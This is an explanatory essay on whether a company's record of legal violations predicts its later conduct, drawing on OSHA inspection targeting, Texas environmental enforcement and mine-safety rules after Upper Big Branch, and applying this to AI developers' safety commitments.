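# Does a company's record of ordinary compliance predict whether it will keep its safety commitments?

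## What a compliance record is and how a prediction from it is tested

A compliance record is the list of breaches that regulators and courts have recorded against a company. Inspectors use these records to decide where to inspect next, and prosecutors use them to decide how severely to treat a new offence. The records might also help predict whether a company will keep its safety commitments. Suppose a company has broken copyright law to gather training data, or labour law in its treatment of staff, and now promises to withhold any AI model that turns out to be dangerous. Should the breach change our confidence in that promise, and if so, by how much?

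Ordinary compliance is how far a company obeys the general laws that bind it, such as copyright, privacy, labour, environmental and workplace-safety law. A safety commitment is a promise to do or not do something to prevent serious harm, whether or not the law requires it. AI developers mostly set out these commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, from tightening security to pausing development. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced such a framework by late 2025.

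### Four questions in one

"Does the record predict anything?" can mean at least four things:

- Will the company break the same law again?
- Will it have accidents?
- Will it keep its promises?
- Will it break a different body of law?

The answers can differ. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 Texas sites, many of them as humdrum as dry cleaners and petrol stations, that fall under federal hazardous-waste or water-pollution law. Most of the violations there were lapses of process, such as storing toxic waste the wrong way, and often no spill or leak went with them. A bad record at such a site could forecast more careless storage and still leave open whether anything will ever leak. (Mining has fuller injury data, so researchers can test that link directly.)

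Promises also differ from laws in that there may be no inspector or fine to enforce them. The headline of Duball's report on the White House safety accord that six AI developers signed in September 2026 reflects this difference: *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that obeys the law only because it is inspected could have a spotless record and still drop a promise as soon as keeping it became expensive. Another company might infringe copyright because it thinks the law is wrong, but keep its safety promises because it is afraid of what its models could do.

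There is some evidence that compliance with one body of law is linked to compliance with another at the same site. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that US paper mills with water-pollution or workplace-safety violations also complied less often with air-pollution rules. But inspectors enforce all of those laws, and the laws apply to the same mill. Predicting whether an AI developer will keep its safety commitments requires a cross-domain prediction, from conduct under one body of law to conduct in another field, and the conduct being predicted is keeping a promise rather than obeying a law.

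### Why a record might predict

The most obvious reason a compliance record might predict later conduct is that managers who tolerate sloppiness probably tolerate it in more than one place and for more than one year. Leisten and Vreugdenhil compared the violations per inspection at each Texas plant with those at the other plants under the same owner, and found a correlation of 0.504 on a logarithmic scale. That accounts for about a quarter of the variation, which is a lot for such a crude measure but leaves most of it unexplained. The US Justice Department reasoned similarly in 2022 guidance to prosecutors, which said that repeat offending may be a sign that a corporation lacks an "appropriate compliance culture" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism*, 2022).

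Compliance depends on skill as well as habit. A company needs people who know the rules and have the authority to stop a project, and without them it will fail at several obligations at once, even with no ill will. It is less clear that this carries over to AI safety, because the lawyers who clear copyrighted works are not the people who test whether a model can help build a weapon. A developer may be weak in one department and strong in the other.

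Another trait is willingness to break a rule when the gain exceeds the likely penalty. It should carry over between fields more than the other traits do, because it belongs to the company's leaders and because a safety promise is hardest to keep when breaking it would benefit the company.

Finally, a company's incentives may not have changed. If competition made cutting corners profitable last year and still does, past breaches will predict future ones whatever the company's character. But its rivals face the same pressure, so in that case the company's record adds little to what an observer could have guessed from its industry.

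### Why a record might mislead

A record contains only the breaches that someone looked for and found. This causes detection bias, which can be large. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds that already existed. It estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed US firms commit securities fraud in a given year. On those figures, ten of every 100 firms commit fraud and about three are caught, which leaves about seven among the 97 firms with clean records. A clean record therefore lowers the estimated probability of fraud only from 10% to about 7%.

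Detection bias also reinforces itself, because plants with worse records are inspected more often. Leisten and Vreugdenhil estimate that an average Texas plant with a clean record has a 28% chance of being inspected in a given year, and that the same plant with one of the worst records has a 44% chance. If an inspector would find two violations on any visit to either plant, the one with the bad record would average 0.88 recorded violations a year from inspections and the other 0.56, even though they behave identically. Dividing violations by inspections removes this error but doesn't correct for changes in how inspectors work. Jin and Lee (2013) found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that giving Florida restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations led to 11% more detected violations.

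When companies keep their own records, biased reporting can make the more dangerous company look safer. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) outlines a study in which Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injury logs of 37 construction companies with the injuries reported to an insurance programme. Companies with a poor safety climate, where workers saw little support for safety in the firm's policies and practices, left 81% of eligible injuries unreported, compared with 47% at companies with a good one, according to the summary in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*. At those rates, a company with a good safety climate and 100 injuries would log 53, while one with a poor climate and 200 injuries would log 38. One cause of underreporting is pressure on the people who treat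 the injured. Over a third of the health practitioners whom the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed had felt pressure from employers or workers to give too little treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded.

Exposure is the amount of activity over which violations or injuries could have arisen. A firm with 50,000 workers will have more injuries than a firm with 50, so comparing raw counts mostly measures size. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) therefore counted injury claims at 33 companies per 100 employees, per 100,000 hours worked and per million dollars of payroll, and stressed the need to adjust for the industry's hazards as well. Texas similarly divides a plant's violations by "complexity points", since some kinds of plant have many more rules to break. There is no agreed unit of exposure for copyright or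 privacy. A developer with a billion users has more chances to offend than a start-up, and it is also a more attractive target for a lawsuit.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad or good period to be followed by a more typical one, even when the underlying conduct hasn't changed. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains it with exam marks. Students with extremely high midterm marks will on average do less well in the final, because part of their first mark was luck. The same happens with organisations. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, penalises hospitals when too many patients have to come back. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* attributed 35% to 48% of the improvement in hospitals under that incentive between 2016 and 2019, depending on the condition treated, to regression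 to the mean. For hip and knee surgery, it accounted for 3.6 points of a 10.4-point improvement. Companies picked out after their worst year will likewise tend to have a better one next, so the improvement is weak evidence that a new policy or a change of attitude caused it.

A compliance record can also be hard to interpret because companies often settle cases without admitting anything, so a settlement may mean guilt or only that a trial would have cost more. The managers responsible may also have left. The Justice Department's 2022 guidance tried to deal with both problems. According to a JD Supra note on the memo, it told prosecutors to look at any factual admissions in the earlier case and to give most weight to recent criminal cases and to misconduct under the same management. JD Supra's *DOJ's New Guidelines on Repeat Corporate Misconduct* adds that similarity to the present offence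 also counts, and that prosecutors should give less weight to criminal conduct more than ten years old and to civil or regulatory settlements more than five years old. Texas erases violations from a plant's score after five years. These are sensible rules of thumb, but age is an imperfect guide to whether the same people are in charge, since a company can replace its whole management in much less than five years or keep the same founder for thirty.

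### From a record to a probability

How much a record should move an estimate depends on three numbers. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the whole group, before anything is known about a particular member. The true positive rate is the share of companies with the bad outcome that had a bad record. The false positive rate is the share of companies without the bad outcome that had a bad record all the same. Together they give the positive predictive value, the share of those flagged as risky that go on to have the bad outcome:

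positive predictive value = (true positive rate × base rate) ÷ [(true positive rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

In an invented example, 1,000 companies make a safety promise, and 50 (5%) break it while 950 keep it. In one version, a bad compliance record is twice as common among the companies that break the promise as among those that keep it (40% against 20%). In the other, it is ten times as common (40% against 4%).

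| Invented example: 1,000 companies | Bad record twice as common among breakers | Bad record ten times as common among breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers with a bad record | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Keepers with a bad record | 190 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| All companies with a bad record | 210 | 58 |
| Chance that a company with a bad record breaks its promise | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| Chance that a company with a clean record breaks its promise | 3.8% | 3.2% |

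With the twofold difference, a bad record nearly doubles the chance of a broken promise, from 5% to 9.5%, but 190 of the 210 companies with bad records still keep their promises. With the tenfold difference, the chance rises to 34.5%, so a company with a bad record is still more likely to keep its promise than to break it. These two percentages do not depend on the arbitrary assumption that 40% of promise-breakers have bad records, because the odds of a breach start at 1 to 19 and a bad record multiplies them by two or ten, giving 2 to 19 or 10 to 19. The figures for clean records do depend on that assumption, which gives 30 of the 50 promise-breakers clean records in both cases.

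A rise from 5% to 9.5% may still be reason enough to look more closely at the company if a broken promise could lead to many deaths.

The base rate matters as much as the record. If half of all companies broke such promises, the same bad records would mean a 67% or a 91% chance of a breach. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a medical test that detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. A positive result is right 82% of the time where half the patients have the disease, but only 19% of the time where one in twenty does. The base rate for AI safety promises is uncertain, and 5% may well be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

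### What makes a test fair

To test a prediction, the outcome has to come after the record. The Texas correlation of 0.504 does not meet this condition because it compares averages over the same years, 2012 to 2020. It shows that co-owned plants resemble each other, but not that a record predicts later outcomes. The test must also adjust for exposure, since a large company may have many violations in both the earlier and later periods simply because it is large.

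The forecast also has to beat a simple baseline. In the invented example, someone who predicts that every company will keep its promise is right 950 times in 1,000. Someone who predicts a breach only from companies with a bad record is right 780 times in the twofold case and 932 times in the tenfold one. Both scores are below the baseline, but this mainly shows that counting correct calls is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events. It is better to count how many of the flagged companies break their promises. In the twofold case, 20 of the 210 companies flagged by their record do, compared with ten or eleven if 210 were picked at random. A forecast from industry and size alone is a harder baseline to beat, because a record that only identifies big firms in dangerous industries adds nothing to it.

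A record can also look like a poor predictor because the regulator acts on it. Leisten and Vreugdenhil at first found no significant relation between plants' violations and their predicted chance of inspection. When they compared each plant with itself over time, a higher chance of inspection went with fewer violations. They explain the first result as two effects cancelling out: less compliant plants get worse scores, and worse scores deter plants from further violations.

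A prediction can be tested only if someone can see the outcome, and outsiders rarely can with frontier safety frameworks. The developer runs the tests itself, publishes little about them and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, faces no standardised external audit. Outsiders can check whether a promised document has appeared. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog alleged on this basis that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to. It is much harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests behind a document.

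Access is improving. California's law lets developers design their own safety practices but gives government bodies power to verify their claims, an approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Trust but Verify*. The European Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) objects that compliance still rests partly on the providers' own criteria, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

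## Past injuries, past violations and the choice of workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about eight million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). It therefore has to guess which ones are dangerous, though complaints and accidents point it to some. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, counted 212,397 factory inspections between 1992 and 2012. About 31% followed a complaint and 2% an accident, while almost half were planned, meaning that OSHA picked the site under a targeting plan.

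OSHA has relied more on injuries than on violations to choose workplaces for planned visits. Site-Specific Targeting, which OSHA's *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025) describes as the agency's primary planned programme outside construction, ranks workplaces by the injury rates that employers report. The current version took effect on 20 May 2025 and runs for two years. It selects workplaces that had high injury rates in 2023, had rising rates, or filed no report, according to AIHA's *OSHA Inspection Program for Workplaces with High Injury, Illness Rates Updated* (2025). *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, adds that some workplaces with low rates are also listed. A site's past violations are not among these criteria.

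### An experiment inside the inspection lists

From 1999 to 2014, an earlier version of the programme used a lottery to choose some of the sites it inspected. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer averaged 12.8 a year per 100 full-time workers at sites on the primary list, compared with 2.3 in the private sector as a whole. If a local office could not inspect every site on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. Only chance separated these sites from the ones left over, so researchers could compare the two groups to measure what an inspection achieves.

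Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared 6,977 sites that the lottery assigned to inspection with 9,164 that it did not, using the lists for 2001 to 2010 (some sites appear in more than one year). They estimated that each actual inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that kept a worker off the job for at least a day) over five years, a fall of 9%. The difference between the two groups was smaller, just under 4%, because after four years OSHA had inspected only 78% of the assigned sites and had also inspected 28% of the others.

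Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed but compatible. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the three researchers' earlier study of random inspections in California found a 9.4% fall in injury rates. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial on 2,520 worksites that found no statistically significant effect. But the trial and a companion analysis could rule out only very large effects, such as inspections cutting injury rates by more than 40%, so they could easily have missed a fall of 9%.

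Johnson and colleagues then asked what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections but chosen the sites differently.

| Rule for choosing sites | Injuries averted, as a multiple of the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier (the actual rule) | 1.0 |
| Highest past injuries, averaged over four years | 1.9 |
| Highest injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
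| Largest effect of an inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

They estimate the social value of better targeting at up to $850 million over the decade. Using more years of injury records would achieve three quarters of the improvement without machine learning. The extra years help because of regression to the mean. As Conversable Economist points out, a poor record over four years is more likely than a single bad year to reflect a real problem. The size of the sites probably contributed to the improvement as well. The machine-learning model predicts the number of injuries at a site, whereas OSHA ranked sites by injuries per worker. Ranking by number favours large sites, where one visit can protect more people.

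### The most dangerous site and the most useful visit

A site's predicted injuries are the number expected without an inspection, and the predicted effect of an inspection is how many of those it would prevent. Suppose that over five years a foundry will have 40 serious injuries even if it is inspected, because its managers will ignore any inspector, while a sawmill will have 20 without an inspection and 16 with one. An agency that ranks sites by predicted injuries will inspect the foundry and prevent none, whereas ranking them by the predicted effect of an inspection would send it to the sawmill, where it would prevent four.

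In the OSHA data, the two rankings gave nearly the same gains. The most likely reason is that a site with many injuries also has many to prevent. If every inspection cuts injuries by 9%, a visit prevents 3.6 injuries at a site that would have had 40 and 0.9 at one that would have had ten, so both rankings put the same sites at the top. The rankings would differ much only if many of the sites with the most injuries were like the foundry.

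The effect of an inspection is also harder to predict than the number of injuries. Johnson and colleagues could check their injury forecasts against what later happened at uninspected sites, but nobody can observe the same site both with and without an inspection. On the lists for 2007 to 2010, assigning a site to inspection averted an estimated 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year among sites with the highest predicted injuries. The figure for sites with the largest predicted effects was 0.6 to 0.7, the reverse of the order in the table. The margins of error are wide enough that neither ranking is clearly better. The gains were similar when the researchers trained their models only on lists from 2001 to 2006, as OSHA would have had to do at the time.

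Predicting whether an AI developer will keep a safety commitment means estimating a level of risk, like predicting the number of injuries at the foundry. Deciding where to send an auditor also requires estimating how the developer would respond to an audit.

### How much do past violations add?

The study does not isolate what past violations add once past injuries, size and industry are known. The appendix lists every predictor that Johnson and colleagues gave their models:

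- **Injuries:** the site's serious injury rate in each of the previous three years, its average number of serious injuries over four years, total days lost, rates of less serious injuries, and how often it had been on a target list.
- **Size and industry:** hours worked, number of employees, and the injury rate and average OSHA penalties elsewhere in the same industry.
- **Inspections:** whether OSHA had ever inspected the site, and whether it had done so after a complaint in the previous three years.
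- **Other characteristics:** location, the age of the site, whether it belonged to a larger firm, and a credit score.

None of these indicates whether inspectors had found violations at the site. The injury predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in serious injuries among uninspected sites excluded from the model's training data, though some of that accuracy must come from size. This is strong evidence that past injuries, together with size and industry, predict future injuries, but it is not evidence about whether violation histories do.

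Mendeloff and colleagues come closer to testing whether one violation predicts another. They took 23,499 factory inspections from 1992 to 2002 that had cited a serious violation of at least one of 91 common safety or health standards, and followed each factory for ten years. For the median standard, only 4.0% of later inspections cited the same standard again. That figure understates how often factories repeated a violation, because an inspector who comes about a complaint may look at nothing else, and safety specialists rarely cite health rules. When the researchers counted only planned inspections by a specialist in the relevant field, the median rose to 7.6%. Even so, most factories seem to have kept to the rule after they were cited for breaking it.

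We would also need the rate for comparable factories without an earlier citation to know whether the citation was informative. A rate of 7.6% would make the old violation a strong warning if the comparison rate were 2%, but the violation would add almost no information if that rate were 7%. Inspectors also read a site's file before they visit and may look harder for the violations listed in it, which would make past violations seem more predictive than they are.

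Older studies that Mendeloff and colleagues review found that inspectors cited about half as many violations in a factory's second inspection as in its first. Employers probably fixed problems after the first inspection, but OSHA was also more likely to return to sites where it had found many violations, so regression to the mean may explain part of the drop.

### Safe firms flagged and dangerous ones missed

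In *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), Adam Finkel, a former director of health standards at OSHA, objected to using injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect. He argued that relying on a single year's rate sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully with the rules, and misses dangerous firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately or because their hazards have not yet caused serious harm.

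Finkel bases the first charge on OSHA's enforcement data but gives no figure for how many flagged firms turned out to be compliant. The gain from using four years of injuries instead of one is better evidence for that charge. The second charge is partly about disease. Finkel cites an estimate that long-term exposure to toxic substances kills about 40,000 US workers a year, while accidents kill about 4,500. An illness that takes decades to develop will not show up in a recent injury log, however badly the site controls its dust or solvents.

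To find dangerous workplaces that had been overlooked, Finkel and colleagues matched OSHA's inspections from 2008 and 2009 with other agencies' enforcement records. OSHA's penalties, used as a measure of how severe the conditions were, were more than five times as high at sites that persistently broke environmental rules as at sites the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had never inspected. This comparison overstates how useful the environmental record is, since the EPA has little reason to inspect small offices or shops, which would get small OSHA penalties anyway. The stronger evidence is that penalties also rose among sites the EPA had inspected, from those in full compliance to occasional violators to persistent ones. Differences in size could still explain some of that rise, and penalties don't measure injuries. Finkel planned to check whether such records would have identified the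 sites of later fatal accidents, which would be a much better test.

Few employers seem to have understated their injuries in OSHA's surveys to avoid inspection. If many had, Johnson and colleagues would have found a cluster of reported rates just below the cut-off for the inspection lists, and they found none. Employers would have struggled to aim for the cut-offs, which usually changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years earlier. The absence of a cluster rules out one kind of manipulation, but the figures may still omit injuries that workers never reported or that employers left out for other reasons.

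### The Severe Violator Enforcement Program

OSHA does have a programme based on violations, the Severe Violator Enforcement Program, which since 2010 has concentrated on employers that break the rules wilfully or repeatedly, or fail to fix a violation after a citation. OSHA lists these employers publicly and must try to inspect them again. In 2022 it extended the programme from a limited set of hazards to all of its standards, according to ISHN's *Changes to OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program*.

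The programme rests on the assumption that such employers will offend again, but OSHA's own evaluation, the *Severe Violator Enforcement Program White Paper* (2013), barely tests it. The paper covers the first 191 cases, 60% of them in construction. By February 2012 inspectors had completed 39 follow-up inspections and given up on 56, nearly all of them in construction, because the employer had gone out of business, the site had closed or the work had finished. Another 66 cases were still in dispute. Employers contested 44% of severe-violator cases, compared with 8% of OSHA cases nationally, which isn't surprising given the size of the sanctions.

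None of the 18 follow-up inspections completed by September 2011 produced a new severe-violator case. That is mildly encouraging, but 18 is a small number, and the employers that inspectors could not find may well have been worse than those they found. The evaluation has no comparison group and does not measure injuries, so it cannot show whether severe violators later hurt more workers than other employers of the same size in the same industry.

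The programme also did little to test whether an employer's violations extended to its other sites. In 2009, the Labor Department's inspector general found that under the programme's predecessor, OSHA had likewise made little effort to check for company-wide violations and had failed to follow up properly in most qualifying cases. OSHA responded by tightening the entry criteria, but few of the new cases led to inspections at the same employer's other sites.

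### From one site to another

Under OSHA's penalty rules, a violation at one of a company's sites can count against it at another. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains that a company cited for an unguarded punch press in Alabama can receive a "repeat" citation two years later for an unguarded grinder in Michigan if OSHA can show that both involved the same general hazard.

In Texas, plants with the same owner tend to have similar environmental records, and Leisten and Vreugdenhil simulated what a regulator could gain by using this. They supposed that Texas could raise each plant's yearly chance of inspection by an average of ten percentage points. For companies with several plants, targeting the extra inspections by each plant's own record reduced the estimated social cost of pollution by 55.3% relative to spreading them evenly, while targeting them by the whole company's record reduced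 it by 76.2%.

In this model, deterrence accounts for 67.5 of the 76.2 points of that benefit. An owner has more reason to comply at every plant when a violation at one brings inspectors to all the others. Only 8.7 points come from the information that one plant's record gives about where else to inspect.

OSHA's injury lists had no such deterrent effect. Sites just above the cut-off for the primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than sites just below it. But among sites that were not inspected, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between those above and below the cut-off. The contrast with Texas makes sense, because Texas publishes its scoring rule, while OSHA did not tell employers that a workplace was on the list until an inspector arrived, so they could not respond to the threat beforehand.

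When companies know where they risk enforcement, some may move their violations elsewhere. *The impact of information frictions within regulators* (Raghunandan and Ruchti, 2024) found that firms caught breaking workplace safety rules in one state then violated less there but more in other states. The shift was stronger towards states where OSHA's offices had more trouble sharing information. This looks more like a calculation about where violations are less likely to be punished than general carelessness, since careless managers have no reason to get worse in Ohio after a citation in Texas. A violation can therefore be a warning about a company's other sites even while the cited site improves.

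OSHA made little use of that warning. Raghunandan and Ruchti found that violations in one state did not trigger proactive inspections in others, so the rise in violations elsewhere is less likely to be just a result of closer scrutiny. Firms that committed another violation in a different state even paid lower penalties, probably because inspectors lacked the documents to justify higher ones.

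## Serious violations, injuries and disasters in mines

Mining is the best place to test whether violations predict injuries, because inspectors visit every mine. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a separate agency from OSHA, must inspect each US mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times. A clean record at a mine therefore usually means that inspectors found few violations, whereas a factory may have a clean record because no one inspected it. Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012) point out in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements* that mine operators are also the only private employers legally required to report every injury, illness and death each quarter.

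The data still have flaws. According to *Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022), MSHA failed to carry out all the required inspections until a campaign that began in October 2007. Only about 46% of inspections between 2004 and 2009 were regular ones. Many of the rest followed earlier violations, accidents or complaints, so mines with bad records still got extra attention.

Operators also differ in what they report. Morantz found that unionised underground coal mines had 13% to 31% fewer traumatic injuries and 27% to 83% fewer deaths than non-union ones, yet reported more injuries overall. The most likely explanation is that non-union mines report a smaller share of their minor injuries.

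### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, methane ignited at the coal face of Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The ignition grew into a small methane explosion and then a massive explosion of coal dust. The disaster killed 29 miners and injured two, and was the deadliest in a US coal mine for nearly 40 years, according to MSHA (2012).

Inspectors issued 515 citations at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2009, while mines with similar workforces and output averaged 292, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Upper Big Branch Mine Had Most Serious Citations Among Massey-owned W. Va* (2010). Of the mine's citations, 202 were for significant and substantial (S&S) violations, those reasonably likely to result in a serious injury or illness. The mine also received 48 orders for "unwarrantable failure" to comply, meaning the operator was more than ordinarily negligent.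 Its rate of non-fatal injuries was about six, compared with four nationally, according to Michigan Public (2010).

Among Massey's West Virginia mines, Ruby Energy ranked first by citations and by fines in 2009, ahead of Upper Big Branch, the mine that later exploded. Ruby Energy had 573 citations and $1.67 million in fines, compared with about $900,000 in fines at Upper Big Branch. Ruby Energy had only 15 unwarrantable failure orders, and ranking the mines by those orders would have put Upper Big Branch first, but it is easier to choose that measure now that we know which mine exploded.

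NPR's *Other Massey Mines Showed A Pattern Of Violations* (2010) reviewed the 2009 records of all 35 of Massey's active underground coal mines and found nine with safety problems similar to those at Upper Big Branch, the mine that exploded in 2010. A regulator who had closed all ten would have prevented the disaster, but would also have closed nine mines that did not explode that year. Those nine may still have been unsafe and avoided an explosion by luck.

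After the Upper Big Branch mine explosion, MSHA issued 369 citations and orders, including 21 for "flagrant" violations, and concluded that the company had enforced a culture that valued production over safety (EHS Today, *MSHA Says Corporate Culture Led to Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion*). That conclusion may well be right, but investigators reached it knowing the outcome, so it doesn't show how many mines with a similar culture never have a disaster.

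### The pattern-of-violations power

The Mine Act of 1977 lets MSHA act on records like this one by notifying an operator that a mine has a "pattern of violations". If inspectors then find another S&S violation within 90 days, MSHA must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes it. This is one of the agency's toughest sanctions because it threatens production.

MSHA hardly used its authority to act against a pattern of violations, as the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported in *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). The agency took nearly 13 years to write the regulations, and it added two restrictions that were not in the Act. It would count only violations that had become final after any appeal, and it would warn operators before issuing a notice. The first restriction gave operators a reason to contest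 citations. Massey had contested, or was late in paying, the penalties for 76% of the S&S violations at Upper Big Branch in 2009.

From 1990 to 2007, district offices of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) judged for themselves which mines had a pattern of violations, and they never put a mine on pattern status. MSHA then introduced a scoring model, which identified 89 mines in five runs by September 2009. The agency excluded 21 of these, ten of them because managers had capped the number of mines that each office or district would have to monitor. It sent warnings to the other 68, and district managers eventually recommended notices for nine.

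MSHA did not use its power against any of the nine. In six cases, the department's lawyers or the commission that hears mine operators' appeals had modified the underlying citations. One of those six operators received a notice in 2008, but MSHA dropped it after the commission modified the citations.

A computer error left Upper Big Branch off MSHA's 2009 list of mines with a potential pattern of violations (POV). The mine met MSHA's revised criteria when the agency screened mines again in late 2010, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA warns mine operators of potential POV status*. But even if the software had worked in 2009, the mine would most likely have received only a warning letter.

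The warnings seemed to help, but many of the warned mines would probably have improved without a warning. Occupational Health & Safety's *Virginia Operator Receives First MSHA Pattern of Violation Notice* (2008) reported that MSHA had warned 43 operators by then and that, according to the agency, all but one had made "significant" improvements. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, since MSHA had picked the mines for unusually bad records over two years. Eight of the ten mines that missed out on a warning because of the caps also later reduced their rate of S&S violations. Ten mines are too few to measure the effect of a warning, however, and inspectors kept visiting them.

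### The criteria since 2013

No mine reached pattern status until 2011, according to ISHN's *MSHA to publish pattern of violations final rule*. The new rule, MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), removed both the advance warning and the restriction to final orders. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) sets out two ways for a mine to qualify. The first is to meet all of these conditions over 12 months:

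- at least 50 citations or orders for S&S violations;
- at least eight of these per 100 inspection hours, or high negligence or reckless disregard in at least 25% of them;
- at least 0.5 "elevated" citations or orders per 100 inspection hours, a category that covers unwarrantable failures, failures to fix a violation, untrained miners and imminent dangers;
- injuries more severe than the average for mines of the same type.

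A mine also qualifies if it has at least 100 S&S citations or orders and at least 40 elevated ones. These thresholds don't adjust for exposure, so mostly large mines will meet them.

Upper Big Branch would have qualified by the second route, with 202 S&S violations and 48 unwarrantable failure orders in 2009. But this is weak evidence that the criteria can predict disasters, because MSHA had settled on the same two thresholds by the time the Department of Labor announced the screening in 2010, after the explosion.

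Very few mines have met the criteria since. MSHA issued three notices in October 2013 (Department of Labor, *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule*). The next went to Fork Creek No. 1, where inspectors had found 8.83 S&S violations per 100 inspection hours, compared with 3.62 at all underground coal mines, according to the Department of Labor. MSHA noted that the mine had also failed to report days lost to injury. Such omissions could keep a dangerous mine below the injury threshold.

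None of more than 13,000 mines met the criteria for a pattern of violations notice in 2016, according to Claims Journal's *MSHA Reports No Mines Eligible for a Pattern of Violations Notice* (2016). MSHA issued no notices between September 2014 and December 2022, according to Aggregates and Mining Today's *MSHA Sees Spike in Pattern of Violations Offenders*. It then issued two in Louisiana, one to a Morton Salt mine and another, in July 2023, to Atalco's Gramercy operation. Later screenings identified a West Virginia coal mine in 2023 and another in April 2024. MSHA postponed the notice for the first and decided against one for the second. The Department of Labor reported that no mine qualified in the year to November 2024, the first time this had happened since 2021.

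No mine met the criteria in 2016, and MSHA took this as a sign that the rule was working. Deterrence may have helped, but the industry can still be dangerous when no mine meets the criteria. None did in 2021, yet the fatal injury rate that year was the highest between 2019 and 2025, according to MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025*. The criteria identify only a handful of extreme offenders, and most deaths evidently happen at other mines.

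The extreme offenders seem to keep offending, though the evidence comes from only two mines, too few to establish a rate. Between their notices and January 2025, inspectors issued 96 withdrawal orders to Morton Salt and 106 to Atalco.

### Forecasting the next quarter's injuries

Officials chose those thresholds by judgement. Morantz and colleagues, working for NIOSH, the US mine-safety research institute, tested whether a statistical model could find dangerous mines more reliably. They combined MSHA's inspection and injury data from 1983 to 2010 with government data on coal mines, which gave them about 300 candidate predictors.

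To shorten the list, they used a regression tree. This procedure finds the predictor and cut-off that split the mines into two groups with the most different injury rates, then splits those groups in the same way until further splits add little. Typically 20 to 30 predictors survived. A forecasting model then gave each survivor a weight:

log(expected injuries) = baseline + log(hours worked) + weighted sum of the predictors

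The hours term adjusts for exposure, so a mine with twice the hours has twice the expected injuries, all else equal. The weights could drift from quarter to quarter to allow for new laws or technology.

The researchers held back data from the last quarter of 2010 to test their predictions. They ranked mines by predicted injury rate and by predicted number of injuries, and compared each ranking with one based on each mine's own average over the previous four quarters. This is a demanding comparison because a mine's recent injuries reflect much of what makes it dangerous.

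Ranking mines by number worked better than ranking them by rate. The ranking by number beat its baseline at identifying mines that would have any injuries whenever the researchers flagged between 75 and 1,200 coal mines, or between 104 and 7,000 other mines. Its advantage was less reliable for shorter lists, which matter most to an agency with few inspectors. The ranking by rate beat its baseline mainly when the researchers flagged a modest number of mines, and otherwise often did worse.

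As with OSHA's inspection lists, past injuries accounted for much of the predictive accuracy, and a complicated model improved on them only somewhat. The test covered a single quarter, so some of the differences may be luck.

The rate-based model for deaths did worse than its baseline and worse than picking mines at random. Morantz and colleagues think this was probably a statistical anomaly, which is plausible, since a useless model will fall below chance about half the time. Only 18 of 1,560 coal mines and 16 of 9,465 other mines had a death that quarter.

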